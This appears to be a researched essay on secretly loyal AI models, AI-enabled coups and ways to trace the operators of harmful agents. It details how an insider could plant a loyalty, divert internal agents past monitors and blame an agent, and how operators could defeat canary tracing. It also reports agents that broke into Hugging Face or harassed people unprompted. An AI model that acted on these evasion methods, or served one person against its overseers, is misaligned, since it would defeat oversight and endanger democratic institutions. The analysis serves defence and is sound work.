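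Training data is the obvious place to look for better evidence. Even thousands of examples that reward a model for favouring one person may not prove intent, because researchers build loyal models for experiments, and their test conversations could leak into a later training set. Change logs should show who or what added the examples, when, and who approved them. A change that one person made outside the normal review, and then tried to delete, would be much more incriminating than a batch that a whole team had approved.

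Knowing whom the behaviour benefits also helps, though the most obvious beneficiary may be the least informative. Suppose an investigator starts with a 10% chance that someone planted the loyalty, then finds that the model favours the company's famous founder. A model could do this by accident, because it learns a great deal about its maker. If 60% of planted loyalties and 30% of accidental ones would favour the founder, the chance rises only to about 18%. If the model instead favours an unknown engineer, as 5% of planted loyalties but only 0.1% of accidental ones would, the chance rises to about 85%. These percentages are invented, but loyalty to the engineer should still be stronger evidence of planting than loyalty to the founder. A rival could also plant a loyalty to frame its apparent beneficiary.

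*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends different investigations depending on whether somebody planted the behaviour or it arose by accident. If somebody planted it, engineers should trace the model's history, work out what triggers the behaviour and go back to a clean state. If it arose by accident, there is no culprit to find, and checks on where the data and code came from may miss the cause. Restricting what the model can do helps in both cases.

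Who should repair the model also depends on whether the loyalty was planted or arose by accident. If it was an accident, the team that trained the model is the natural choice, because its members know the system best and have no reason to preserve the fault. If somebody planted the loyalty, that person may be on the team or in charge of it. The developer's own AI tools may also share the loyalty, so using them for the repair could reintroduce it.

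An outside auditor may have a conflict of interest too. Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret loyalties in government AI* argues that the US executive branch has every incentive to look for models that favour their developer, but none to look for models that favour the executive branch itself. The safest auditor is someone who could not have planted the loyalty and cannot gain from it. Until investigators can tell from the logs who planted it, it seems sensible to keep everyone who could have done so away from the repair, without treating any of them as guilty. The repair would probably take longer, but handing the model back to the person who corrupted it would be worse.

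### Reasons for doubt

Few people could plant a loyalty in a leading model, and most of them work among colleagues who could notice. The loyalty also has to be precise. If a trainer wants a model to favour one ruler but it learns to favour authoritarian governments in general, it soon attracts attention. Lamerton and Roger's main models were very precise, but in a deliberately simplified version the loyalty also appeared for similar politicians in up to a fifth of tests.

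*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than accidental misalignment, partly because they require an attacker. An attacker who uses AI researchers has to give them instructions, and a company can search its employees' conversations with AI for those instructions. The attacker will also want to check that the loyalty works, and defenders might be able to use the same check. Once a company catches the attacker, it can dismiss them and retrain the model.

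These defences are good against an engineer but weaker against the chief executive, who may control both the logs and the people who read them. Comparing models from different companies could help in that case, since one person is unlikely to have corrupted all of them. If one model ranks the brother's firm first and two others rank it fourth, the council has a reason to ask questions. But the comparison only works if the models have similar ability, and according to the same article, one company will more likely than not pull far ahead eventually.

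It is also unclear how far the experiments apply to a sophisticated loyalty. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that in standard research on planted behaviours, the attacker fixes both the trigger and the response in advance. According to the research agenda, it is still an open question whether anyone can build a model that chooses for itself when and how to help its beneficiary.

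A model that secretly served one person might be harder to detect than the models in these studies. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training of the kind they used changes only a small, recognisable part of a model's internal activity, which may make their models unusually easy to audit. But a model with a broad loyalty would act on it more often, giving auditors more chances to catch it.

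Each of those acts could still look like an ordinary judgement. Suppose ten equally good firms bid for every contract, and the loyal model doubles the brother's chance of winning from 10% to 20%. Someone who only watched the results would need to see about 70 contracts to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual 5% significance level. An auditor could find it much faster by swapping the firms' names on identical bids, but only if they thought to test that firm.

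## Could one person take political power this way?

The most ambitious thing one person could attempt with obedient AI is to take over a country, which until now has required other people's help. A general needs soldiers, and a president needs ministers, police and tax officials. Any of these people can refuse, warn somebody or change sides. In October 1973, Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned rather than do it, and his deputy also refused. The third official in line obeyed, but the refusals helped turn the dismissal into a public scandal, and Nixon left office within ten months.

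Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups argues that this check would disappear if AI could do the work of the people who might refuse. Nobody is known to have attempted such a coup, so the case for concern is based on the history of ordinary coups, reasoning about future AI, and a few figures on how AI companies work today.

### Why plotters need other people

The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a military coup succeeds by making soldiers expect it to succeed. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report, explains the theory on Daniel Filan's podcast, in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Soldiers rarely want to fight each other, so each tries to join whichever side the others are joining. The plotters therefore seize a radio station, announce that the army supports them, and wait. If nobody objects, the announcement starts to come true. A tenth of the army can win this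 way even if most of the other soldiers would prefer the coup to fail, as long as those soldiers don't know that they agree with each other.

Keeping power takes more cooperation than seizing it. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back because so many people were discontented and the country couldn't function without them.

Recruiting helpers is also dangerous, because each of them might give the plot away.

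Filan asked why the companies that make fighter planes don't stage coups. Davidson answered that they would need soldiers to use the weapons, and that several rival suppliers would have to conspire. He worries that AI could remove both obstacles, because autonomous weapons don't need soldiers and one or two companies might supply the AI for all of these weapons.

### The argument in six premises

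Forethought's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Taking over a country and keeping it requires the work of many people, who can refuse, leak or defect.
2. AI will become able to do enough of that work, including the use of force.
3. Either governments and armies will give the work to AI, or a small group will have AI so far ahead of everyone else's that it won't need them to.
4. That AI will serve one person or a small group.
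5. Someone in that position will try to take power.
6. Nobody else will be able to stop them in time, or undo the result.

History supports the first premise well. The others are predictions, and the conclusion needs all of them.

Forethought's three risk factors are mainly ways the fourth premise could come true. The simplest is an AI workforce openly loyal to its leader. An army in a hurry might train its robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. If the president then gave an illegal order, some of the robots might carry it out, even though nobody had planned a coup when designing them. Davidson told Filan that US law might even allow robots that simply obey the commander-in-chief. He thinks this would violate the spirit of the constitution, but the people who wrote it had no reason to consider a robot army.

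A secret loyalty would have the same effect without the public argument.

The third risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest AI. Some concentration already exists. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), three companies accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces in 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi quotes Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies also have internal models more powerful than the ones they sell. But a company's lead over the public doesn't give one person exclusive access, because many of its employees use the internal models. Forethought expects that group to shrink as companies restrict dangerous capabilities and replace researchers with AI.

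All three risk factors depend on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when Forethought published its report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. But Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said METR had also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

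### Three routes to power

| Route | How it would work | What it needs that does not exist yet |
|---|---|---|
| A coup with military AI | Someone gains control of robots and drones through the chain of command, a secret loyalty or hacking, then turns them on the government | Machines that can fully replace soldiers, in wide enough use to decide a struggle for the capital |
| A privately built force | Someone with exclusive access to AI designs and makes weapons without human workers | AI that does years of weapons research in months, and robots that can build and run factories |
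| Dismantling checks from office | A head of state uses AI to outmanoeuvre opponents and replaces reluctant officials with obedient systems | AI that plans political strategy better than the best humans and can do most of a ministry's work |

A plotter using military AI wouldn't need to control all of it. Davidson thinks 10% would be enough if the designers of the other 90% had told it to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. That instruction would leave the plotter's 10% unopposed, even though it sounds like a sensible precaution.

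A privately built force needs the largest technical advance. Building an army today takes many people and a long time, which makes it very hard to hide. Robots would have to become good enough to do all the work, which is a bigger obstacle than their cost. Forethought cites a rough estimate that running a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour, and that this could fall below $1 with mass production.

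Dismantling checks on power while in office needs the least new technology, because leaders have already done it without AI. Davidson cites Venezuela and, more recently, Hungary. AI could speed up the process well before it outperforms the best human strategists. Forethought points out that governments often leave legal powers unused because they lack staff, and cheap AI labour would let them use those powers fully. A government that could fund itself by taxing AI companies would also have less reason to keep its citizens prosperous, as is already true of some oil-rich governments.

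Davidson expects AI to master persuasion before political strategy. Training data contains many conversations that show what persuades people, but political manoeuvres are harder to learn from, because they happen in a complicated society and their results take time to appear.

### When a plotter needs secrecy

A successful coup can't stay secret, because the new ruler has to tell people who is in charge. But the plotter may need to hide the preparation, and how much of it they need to hide depends on who they are.

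A president can prepare largely in public. She can order ministries to adopt AI and require it to follow her directives, and defend both policies as ways to save money or protect the country. People know she is giving the orders and can see their effects, but they disagree about what she wants. By the time her aim is clear, she may have replaced the officials who could have stopped her.

Someone building a private force could run a drone factory openly, because a factory that makes civilian drones might be able to switch to military ones, but they would have to hide its purpose. An officer who plans to hack the army's machines has to keep the plan secret only until the day of the coup.

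An insider at an AI company who plants a secret loyalty in a model has to keep it hidden for much longer than a president would. Davidson points out that somebody could invent a better test five years later, run it on a stored copy of the model and expose the scheme. This is one reason he thinks a president is less likely to be caught than a company executive.

If a coup fails, the plotter can also blame the AI. Suppose a president's drones surround parliament and then withdraw because other units don't join them. She could say that the drones malfunctioned, and investigators would have to check her claim against command logs that she may control.

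### An insider at an AI company

Suppose a senior executive at an AI company wants its next model, which the army is likely to buy, to obey her in a crisis. She can't tell her staff, so she gives the work to AI agents.

Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. Nothing suggests that anyone there has tried to use them to take power. If the executive's company had as many agents and she diverted 1% of them, those 300 agents, running around the clock, would work as many hours a week as 1,260 people with 40-hour jobs. They might achieve much less than those people, because AI still needs supervision. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research, which means that it completes most of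 a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Anthropic says Claude isn't fully autonomous in any of the work the company measured.

The executive first needs a model that will help her. AI companies keep research versions with few safety limits, and she can say she needs one to work faster. A colleague who controls access might ask why, but may find it hard to refuse a superior.

Her agents then have to change the next model's training, which leaves traces in the training data, the record of code changes and the use of computing power. A colleague who found these traces might not be alarmed, because researchers also build disloyal models to test whether auditors can detect them. Forethought accepts that it is hard to write rules that stop the plot but allow this research.

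The altered model also has to pass its tests. Davidson thinks a plot would ideally include both the team that shapes the model's behaviour and the team that checks it. An executive working alone would need to know how the checkers plan to test the model, and a company can make that harder by keeping the teams' work separate. She also can't foresee every test that employees and customers will try.

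Even if the army buys the model, it probably won't put a general-purpose model in direct control of its weapons. Davidson expects hundreds of specialised AI systems, made by contractors with their own reviewers, to control different equipment. The loyalty would have to spread into enough of these systems unnoticed, which he says might prove impossible.

Monitoring could catch her earlier, but it probably wouldn't if each step looked ordinary. Anthropic screens every action before its agents carry it out. In August 2026, it screened more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. If the executive's company did the same, and her plot took 2,000 agent actions that each looked as ordinary as the average, the monitor would have about a 4% chance of blocking at least one.

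A second system at Anthropic examines agents' work afterwards. According to Mint, it flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them. Those 50 are the highest-priority cases, so a transcript in which an agent wrote openly about a coup would be much more likely than average to reach a human. But a monitor that looks mainly for agents exceeding their instructions could miss agents that faithfully carry out bad ones. Forethought therefore recommends that reviewers look at patterns across many sessions and compare them with each person's duties. For example, it would be suspicious if an executive with no role in training had agents that repeatedly edited training data.

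The company may also have fewer people who could notice the plot. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic considers it possible that companies of 100 people will do the work of 10,000 or more, and that human review of code is already a bottleneck at Anthropic. If one employee in a thousand could spot the plot, a company of 10,000 would have ten such people, while a company of 100 would probably have none. Outsiders could fill some of this gap. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from other organisations and give them access comparable to that of employees.

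Suppose a colleague finds training examples that reward the model for obeying the executive. The executive can say that an agent added them on its own, which many people would find believable after agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to. If her colleagues accept this, they will fix the agent and leave her free to try again. Her instructions to her agents would contradict her story, so they are the evidence she most needs to delete.

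### Objections to the argument

Filan raised the objection that if a plotter can use AI to seize power, other people can use AI to stop them. Davidson replied that a plotter with exclusive access would have better AI than the defenders. A president's control over the army's robots would also protect her from rivals with equally good AI, because their AI could suggest ways to resist but could not take command of the government's machines. The reply about the president is convincing. The one about exclusive access depends on one company getting far ahead, and the executive would have a much harder time if the army bought from two companies and used each one's AI to check the other's.

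*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (November 2025) found that AI did not yet appear to let individuals or small groups seriously threaten a nation's survival. Most of the break-ins described earlier happened after it was published, but none of them came close to bringing down a government.

Another objection is that armies and ministries are slow to change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades rather than years. They think organisations adopt technology much more slowly than laboratories invent it, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and that a capable AI system has no power until people give it some. Forethought replies that a threat of war could push armies to deploy AI before it is ready, and that a coup needs only part of an army.

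Slow adoption is probably the best reason to doubt that anyone could soon stage a coup with military AI. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a sitting president could use AI to dismantle checks on their power, because much of a ministry's work is reading and writing documents, which AI can already do without robots.

AI models may also refuse to help, but they don't always, and a plotter can choose which model to ask. *HarmProfile* (2026) includes a case in which one model, MiniMax-M2.7, answered a question about how to plan a military coup, though a general answer wouldn't get a plotter very far. Much of the preparation would also look harmless. Lobbying is legal, and finding a security flaw is the first step towards either exploiting it or fixing it.

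A refusal would matter most in the final stage of a coup, when machines are ordered to use force against a parliament. A robot that refused would be doing what a loyal soldier does now. So how armies train their machines to respond to illegal orders is probably more important than whether a chatbot will discuss coups.

Filan objected that a plotter who can build an AI with hidden loyalties should worry that it has hidden aims of its own. He doubted that a company executive, who already lives comfortably, would accept a 5% chance of handing the world to a machine. Davidson answered that if the company is willing to release the model anyway, it has already accepted most of that risk, and that training the model to obey one person doesn't obviously make it more likely to have other aims. But he agreed that a plotter would want to spread the model faster than a cautious company would, and that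 fear of the model could hold them back.

This fear protects the public only if the plotter feels it. A plotter who wrongly trusts the AI could still carry out the coup, and everyone else would then live under a dictator until the AI took over.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects more generally that concentrated power is not enough to establish a catastrophe. An argument that catastrophe would follow also has to explain why the available ways of correcting the problem would fail. Forethought argues that strikes and civil disobedience would fail because the new ruler could replace the strikers with AI. This would require AI capable of running most of an economy, which is much harder than controlling a capital for a day. Someone who seized power before AI could do this would have the same problem as the soldiers in Ghana.

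### Davidson's 10%

Filan asked Davidson how likely an AI-enabled coup is in the United States. "I'd say 10%, but it's very made up," he replied. This is one researcher's judgement about a kind of event that has never happened, and he gave no time frame.

He thinks it likely that a few companies will develop extremely capable AI, and that their leaders will use it to gain at least a little more influence. He is less sure that any of them would do something as drastic as planting a secret loyalty, or that it would work. To reach the figure, he gave these two steps about 40% each as an illustration, which makes 16% for both, and described the result as roughly in the range of 10%. He then wondered whether the figure should be higher, because a president could also attempt a coup without help from a company's leaders.

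The result depends heavily on the guesses. If each step has a 20% chance, the result is 4%, and at 60% each it is 36%. The estimate is therefore too imprecise for deciding how much a government should spend on prevention. But even 4% would be very high for an event that could end democracy in the United States, so the argument is worth taking seriously even without a more precise number. Davidson considers the risk greater in countries such as China and Russia, where the leader already controls most of the institutions that might resist.

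### Power short of a coup

One person could gain a lot of power without taking over a country, and could do it with less capable AI. They could move a share price by getting people to believe a false rumour for a few hours, and may need to win only one shareholder vote to take control of a company.

Elections can also be close. Suppose a mayor wins by 150 votes out of 20,000. The other candidate would have won if 76 of the mayor's supporters had switched sides. If one private conversation in 100 changes a vote, switching 76 votes takes 7,600 conversations. At ten minutes each, a single canvasser would need nearly 1,270 hours, while a set of agents could finish in a weekend. The 1% success rate is invented, and the other side may have agents too. But the operator doesn't need superhuman AI, and only has to hide that one person is behind all the conversations.

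*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, quotes one anonymous expert who thinks that large-scale manipulation could give whoever controls it "proxy lobbying power within organisations and voting power within democracies". But the evidence that AI can sway large groups on social media is still thin.

Officials are better placed because they already have legal powers over other people. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes voting as the way people keep a government's aims in line with their own. It adds that those in power can restrict the people in turn, and may be better able to use AI to do so. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) points out that AI greatly reduces the money and labour needed to watch a whole population.

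Suppose a city's head of licensing uses AI agents to check restaurants' paperwork, and tells the agents to start with owners who donate to the opposition. Every violation the agents find is real. A fined owner can't tell from the notice why the city chose her restaurant, and neither can the judge who hears her appeal. Someone with the full list of inspections could notice the pattern if, for example, the city had checked 40 of the 50 opposition donors and only 100 of the other 1,000 owners. Without AI, the head of licensing would have had to tell human inspectors whom to visit, and one of them might have told a newspaper.

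## What would make the operator visible, and at what cost?

When an agent harms someone, tracing its operator means matching the victim's record of what the agent did with the vendor's record of the account behind it. The victim doesn't know which vendor to ask. Even the right vendor may have millions of sessions running at once and can't tell which one produced a threatening email. According to an opinion piece in TechRadar, the US guidance on control incidents leaves victims "dangerously exposed".

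### Tracing an agent by what it reads

Chocron and colleagues propose to join the two records with canaries, which are distinctive signals placed in something the agent will read. If an agent were harassing a shopkeeper by email, the procedure would go roughly like this:

1. The police, or another body that vendors have agreed to deal with, ask the shopkeeper to send a reply that contains an invented order number.
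2. The agent reads the reply. Its program passes the text to the hosted model, so the order number ends up in the vendor's log.
3. The police note when the agent read the message. They send the order number to each participating vendor and ask it to search the sessions that were active around that time.
4. The vendor finds the matching session and its account. It can warn the operator, suspend the account, or hand over the details once the police have the legal authority to receive them.

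The vendor searches only a narrow window of time, so the work involved depends on how busy the vendor was then, not on the size of its archive. Nobody has to register an agent beforehand.

This is easy with an agent that answers messages. If the agent contacts people but doesn't answer messages, the police have to guess where it will go next. For example, an agent working through a company's staff directory will probably reach the next name on the list. A wrong guess wastes the canary but doesn't implicate anybody.

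An agent that has stopped can't read a new canary, but any text it read earlier can serve as one if no other session contained that text around the same time. In principle, vendors could have searched their logs for the comment in which Shambaugh rejected MJ Rathbun's code. However, other people's agents may have read the same public page, and vendors can only search logs they have kept.

### From codes to meanings

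The invented order number is an exact-text canary. When nothing filtered the agent's input, Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they planted in conversations and in the responses of practice websites. When they added a program that strips out identifiers, 90% of the codes in filenames still reached the model, compared with 24% of those in a web page's hidden description tags.

The filter also made the agent worse at its task of breaking into the practice websites. Its success rate fell from 46% to 27%, and to 9% with a filter that looked specifically for canaries. An operator who wants to hide would do better to use a program that rewords everything before the model sees it, because this destroys the codes without having to identify them.

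Chocron and colleagues therefore developed a second kind of canary, based on meaning, style or structure. The signal might be that a caller is angry, or that a web page is a price list. An angry message is still angry after it is reworded. The operator could have a program rewrite it as a calm one, but that would remove information the agent needs for its task. A scam agent that receives a calm version of a furious victim's message will probably choose the wrong reply.

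Many people are angry at any given moment, so anger alone can't identify anyone. The police would draw several properties at random from a long list and work all of them into the conversation. The vendor would run a small classifier over the sessions in the window and report those that showed enough of the chosen properties. In one test, the list had 30 properties, the researchers planted five, and a session counted as a match if the classifier found three.

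The operator may know the list of 30 properties but can't know which five the police drew. If he reliably suppresses ten of the 30 in every message, he has a 19% chance of removing enough of the five to escape. Suppressing 15 raises the chance to 50%, and he would have to suppress 28 to be certain of escaping.

### How well the canaries worked

The researchers tested meaning-based canaries, planting five each time, on 12-turn conversations that a small language model had generated, on real web pages, and on an agent that attacked 15 practice websites. "Rewording" means a program rephrased all input without knowing about the list. "Targeted rewriting" means the program knew the list and altered every listed property it noticed.

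| Setting | Marked sessions found | After rewording | After targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Attacks on practice websites | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

An informed operator defeated the method in four out of five conversations. Chocron and colleagues explain that a short conversation shows each property in only a few places, while a web page repeats its purpose in headings, menus and text. Planting nine canaries made the method much harder to defeat. Targeted rewriting then reduced detection only from 100% to 84.7%, and it damaged the messages, doubling their length and removing more than a quarter of their names and numbers.

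That damage is the best support for the claim that evading detection makes the agent worse at its task. But the researchers measured damage and detection in separate runs, with different numbers of canaries, so they can't say how much a scammer would lose by getting detection down to 19.2%, and it might be very little.

An operator could also drop every session that looks marked. Since he doesn't know which of the listed properties were drawn, he would have to drop anything that contains several of them, and many ordinary sessions do. In the tests, this meant discarding 84.0% of unmarked conversations and 45.9% of unmarked web pages. Few scams would still be worthwhile if the scammer had to ignore five out of six potential victims.

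False matches are a serious obstacle even at low error rates. If there are 100,000 conversations during the search, an error rate of 1.5% produces 1,500 innocent matches. At a stricter setting, with nine canaries and six needed for a match, the method found 79.0% of marked conversations and wrongly matched 0.20% of the others, which would still be 200 people. The police could repeat the search with a fresh draw of canaries and keep only accounts that matched twice. If the errors were independent, fewer than one innocent account would remain on average, but the guilty account would match both times in only 62% of cases. This is optimistic, because some people's ordinary writing probably triggers the classifier every time. Chocron and colleagues treat the result as a ranked list for human reviewers, which seems right.

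They also acknowledge weaknesses in the tests. The marked web pages and website attacks were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. The false-match rate for the attacks comes from only 150 sessions, so one error changes it by 0.7 percentage points. The protocol also assumes an honest vendor. The researchers ran all of it on their own systems, so it still needs a trial with a real vendor's traffic.

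The vendor can use a successful trace to identify which account ran the agent and which session to read. The trace doesn't show whether anyone ordered the act, but the operator's instructions are often in the same log.

### Number plates for agents

Investigators could skip this search if agents carried identification. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, roughly one chat session or one running agent with its own history. The ID would contain a unique string and any other information needed by whoever deals with the instance, such as the name of the company that runs the system or a link to past incidents.

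IDs could also expose one person behind many agents. In one example, a user tells an agent to run an influence campaign, and the agent creates copies that each work on a different target. If every copy's ID points back to the original, an investigator who finds one copy can find the rest.

Anyone can claim a name, so an ID is of little use unless the recipient can check it. Chan and colleagues list three attacks. An attacker could alter a genuine ID on its way to the recipient, which encrypted connections guard against, or invent a false one, which digital signatures guard against. An attacker could also attach somebody else's genuine ID to their own agent. For this, Chan and colleagues suggest existing standards that tie a label to a particular piece of content.

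An agent's ID must still lead to a person or company to make the operator visible. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes identity binding, in which somebody verifies who the person or company is and links that identity to the agent or its actions. The paper compares this to car number plates, which the public can see but only authorised people can match to a name. A trusted intermediary could similarly hold operators' names and release one when a court requires it.

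An ID's scope also matters. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work only within one service, from global ones, which work across the internet. A forum username is local, so it won't help the victim of a scam that began on the forum and ended at a bank. A global identifier would help, but it would also let anyone who collects such identifiers follow an innocent operator from site to site.

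The number plate comparison also shows the limits of registration. A plate identifies the car's keeper, but it doesn't show who was driving or whether they hit the wall on purpose. Customers of the guilt-tripping retention agent, for example, would learn nothing new if it were registered.

Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with IDs. For example, services might slow down agents without IDs but should still admit them. Careful companies would register their agents under such a voluntary system, but extortionists wouldn't, so registration would help mostly with accidents. That would still be useful, because in an accident like the Hugging Face intrusion, the operator doesn't want to hide and the victim needs a way to contact them.

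### Where the American standards stand

NIST began working on agent identity in February 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* lists research on agent security and identity as one of the initiative's three priorities. In the same month, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper for NIST's cybersecurity centre, and invited comments. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes the aim as tracing each action to the agent's own identity, and then to the human who delegated its permissions.

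That would be real progress on tracing operators, but someone who gives an agent permission to use a system hasn't necessarily ordered what the agent does with it. For example, an office manager who let an agent use the company's mail server in March may know nothing about the email it sent in June.

On 27 October, NIST followed up with ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke. A log the agent can't alter should record its actions. The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, which is close to the distinction investigators need.

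NIST accepts that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten. It plans demonstrations and a detailed practice guide, but the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still describes a "potential" project and asks for comments. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.) According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity work, said standards are normally much more mature before his team starts this kind of project. The concept paper had drawn about 650 responses, most with dozens of pages attached.

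The US government has the same problem with its own agents. According to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the intelligence official Doug Cossa said that federal agencies have no unified system for establishing an agent's identity. CISA (2026) and partner agencies in the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK also listed "accountability gaps" among the risks of adopting agents.

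Even a finished standard may leave the user's intent unverified. At the conference where Galluzzo spoke, Dominic Forrest of the identity company iProov worried about agents that present a valid login when nobody has checked what their user wanted them to do. The problem is real, though iProov has an interest in it because it is promoting a way to verify intent.

One way to make the operator visible is to have a human approve each important step and keep a record of the approval. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that people who receive too many requests learn to click "allow" without reading them. Attackers already exploit this habit by sending login prompts until the victim accepts one. When requests are this frequent, a signed approval may prove little more than that somebody clicked.

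### Proving that a person exists

When opinion may be manufactured, readers need to know how many people are speaking more than they need to know their names. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that lets someone prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are.

*Personhood Credentials* (2025), a later paper on how to design them, describes three parties. An issuer checks that the user is a real person, perhaps from documents or a biometric scan, and gives them a credential. The user presents a proof based on the credential to a service provider, which checks it and learns only that the user holds a valid credential. This relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. One existing scheme uses iris patterns to make sure nobody enrols twice.

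If the issuer gives each person only one credential, a service can limit each credential to one account. The resident with forty accounts on the town's planning forum would then need forty people's credentials. He could rent them for $800, at an invented price of $20 each. A swarm of 10,000 would cost $200,000. It would also involve 10,000 people who might talk about it, which brings back some of the difficulty that conspirators had before AI.

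A credential doesn't prove that a human wrote anything, because its holder can let an agent post from the account. It also doesn't identify the AI system involved, as Chan and colleagues point out. It could still be useful for agents as well as people. Chan and colleagues suggest that an agent's ID might reveal only that some real person is responsible for it. If Moltbook had used such IDs and given each owner a consistent pseudonym, readers could have seen which agents shared an owner without learning who the owner was.

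### Watching the people in charge

The executive who corrupts her company's model and the head of licensing who sends inspectors after opposition donors both use their own accounts on systems they are supposed to run. Tracing tools and personhood credentials won't expose them, because they hide their instructions, not their identities. But those instructions pass through systems their organisations control, so the organisations can record them.

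A useful log would record who gave each instruction and to which model. It would have to resist tampering, and its keeper shouldn't answer to the person giving the instructions. In a common design, each entry contains a short fingerprint calculated from the previous entry, so altering an old entry changes every fingerprint after it. If an outsider holds a copy of the latest fingerprint, even the chief executive can't rewrite last month's entries without being detected. The head of licensing could still avoid typing "start with the donors" by giving the agents a bare list of names. But the log would record that she chose the names, and an auditor could ask her why.

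Parts of such a system are in use, including Anthropic's screening of its internal agents. In May 2025, the company also announced that access to a model's weights would require approval from two people. This makes a model harder to steal, but it doesn't require a second person to approve an instruction to change the model.

Outside investigators have also examined a developer's records at least once, at OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion. The outside evaluators Anthropic plans to bring in would be more useful against a slow plot, because they would be there before anything went wrong.

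According to National Law Review, the US agencies' voluntary practices from October recommend independent external auditors and strict limits on access. They also advise developers to start or resume training only when the organisation's leadership is satisfied with the risk assessment. Requiring the leadership's approval makes sense if the danger is a wayward agent, but it offers no protection against the leadership itself.

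The stronger safeguards are still mostly proposals. They include tamper-resistant logs of every instruction to a powerful model, two-person approval for changes to training, and sharing access to the strongest systems among several independent parties. Forethought recommends sharing access so that no small group has these systems to itself.

Two-person approval depends heavily on who picks the second person. Say that two of an executive's 20 eligible colleagues would go along with her plot. If she can choose her approver, she will choose one of them. If the system assigns an approver at random, her chance of getting approval is 10%, and with two random approvers it falls to about 0.5%. She could keep trying, but each failed attempt would show the plan to an honest colleague. The drawback is that ordinary work also has to wait for approval.

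Sharing access has a more serious drawback: each additional party can check what the others are doing, but it can also misuse the model or let it be stolen. For a model that can break into government networks, giving outsiders supervised access would probably be better than giving them copies.

### Ways to stay hidden

An operator who runs a model on their own machine has no vendor, so there are no vendor logs in which a canary could appear, and nobody else can issue the agent's ID. Chocron and colleagues exclude this case from their protocol. But many people run open models through hosting companies such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI, which have customer accounts and can keep logs, so an operator using an open model may still be traceable.

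NIST says locally run agents make it hard to keep a central register, and recommends running them in a restricted environment. A company can impose this on its staff, but an attacker will ignore it. Platforms can do more, because even a self-hosted agent needs accounts to post from and a way to collect money. A personhood check on a forum works the same way wherever the model runs. So locally run agents probably leave a smaller gap in oversight for propaganda on large platforms than for break-ins, where the attacker doesn't have to register with the victim.

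If the operator uses stolen accounts, the search finds the wrong person. The agent that Symantec caught ran on AI services that other people had left exposed, so a canary would have led to the owners of those services. Ordinary keys for AI services make such theft easy. NIST points out that anyone who obtains a static key can use it, so the key doesn't prove identity, and that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Newer systems can require callers to prove they hold a second secret that never leaves their device, which makes a copied key useless. This doesn't protect an exposed server, which will use its own secret for anyone who reaches it. The trace would still let a vendor cut the agent off, as long as nobody treats the account holder as the culprit.

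Many people also share their passwords with their agents. A bank or shop then sees what looks like its customer logging in and may have no way to tell that it was an agent.

Finally, an operator can spread an agent over several vendors, as MJ Rathbun's did. The police can send the same canary to all of them, and one match is enough to find an account, but the vendors would still have to combine their logs to reconstruct what the agent did. A determined operator could also avoid a match by splitting five marked messages two, two and one among three vendors, so that none of them sees the three properties needed. For this to work, the operator would have to avoid sending any model the earlier conversation, which would make the agent forgetful.

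### Who else becomes visible

A tool that finds the operator of a harmful agent can also find the operator of a harmless one. A government that has banned a newspaper could plant a canary in one of the newspaper's articles and ask vendors which accounts' agents had read it. The answer would include everyone who had asked a hosted agent to summarise it.

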